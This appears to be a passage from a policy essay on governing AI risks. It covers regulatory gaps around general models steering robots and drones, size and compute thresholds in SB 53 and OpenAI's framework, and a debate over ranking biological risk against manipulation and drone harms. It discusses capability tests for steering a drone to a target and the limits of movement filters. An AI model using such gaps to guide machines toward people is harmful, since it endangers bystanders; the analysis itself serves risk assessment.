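The robot's manufacturer may have assessed the machine only with its own controller. The AI developer may have tested whether the model helps with weapons and hacking, but not whether it can steer a robot. The person who connects the model to the robot might not count as a manufacturer or an AI developer, and a duty to assess safety won't have much effect on someone who intends harm. Perlo and colleagues argued in their survey of AI in physical systems that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles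 don't address all the risks.

Deliberately killing someone with a robot is a crime whichever program steers it, but the rules leave a gap in prevention. No rule clearly requires anyone to find out how well a general model can steer a machine towards a person, or to add safeguards once the model becomes good at it.

The size thresholds widen this gap. OpenAI's legal framework and SB 53 focus on incidents with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. An attacker with one robot might kill several people, which is far below that level. A hundred such attacks could kill hundreds of people without any of them qualifying, because the definition applies to each incident separately. Most fraud is excluded for the same reason, however large the yearly total.

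SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A small program that guides a drone to a target takes far less computing to train, so the law would not cover it even if a private company sold it. Training compute is a fair proxy for the broad ability that matters for advice on many subjects, but a poor one for a single narrow and dangerous skill.

The untested combination is probably a minor source of harm now. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get the robot dog to fetch a ball, and an attacker would do better with a purpose-built program or a practised pilot. But models have improved quickly at connecting to robots and programming them. If they improve as quickly at steering robots, they could gain that ability before anyone has agreed on how to measure it.

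A company could define a threshold for machines by testing whether a novice with its model is better at getting an unfamiliar robot or drone to reach a moving target than a novice with only the manufacturer's software. NIST's draft guideline already suggests testing whether a model can fly a drone to a target. Deciding what to do after a bad result is harder, because useful robots also have to approach people, and a filter that checks only movement commands may not be able to tell a delivery from an attack.

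### Critics of the priorities

Some critics think the frameworks give biology too much weight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes implies that written help removes only a small part of the difficulty of making a weapon, and the laboratory trial with novices gives this some support. On this view, the table ranks a harm that hasn't happened above harms people already suffer, such as theft by criminals using AI-made fakes and killing by armies using drones.

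When OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework, it drew a different objection. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and noted that some of the faults were common to other AI companies. The objection is to dropping manipulation, not to the attention biology gets, and a company can track both. Without manipulation on the list, OpenAI has no threshold that would force a decision if models became much better at it. OpenAI replied that monitoring suits influence campaigns better than tests before release do. That is reasonable for campaigns that use its own service, but monitoring doesn't help with models that people have downloaded.

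Defenders of the current priorities point to the size of the worst case. In an invented example, AI-assisted biology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, while AI-guided drones outside war kill 200 people every year. The expected deaths are 1,000 a year from biology and 200 from drones, so biology deserves more attention even though it kills no one in most years. Defenders also argue that society can learn from frequent harms. Banks change their checks after a wave of fraud, and airports buy detectors after a scare, but the first large epidemic might be a disaster before anyone can learn from it.

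The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, biology's expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year and drones rank first. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak differ by much more than this change.

The next pound should go to the measure that would prevent the most deaths, which may not target the threat with the most expected deaths. With the original figures, a filter that reduced the biological risk by 10% would save 100 lives a year on average, and drone detection that stopped 60% of attacks would save 120. A government could therefore agree that biology is the larger danger and still spend more on drone detection. An AI company faces a different choice, because it can install the filter right away but can do almost nothing to protect the airport.
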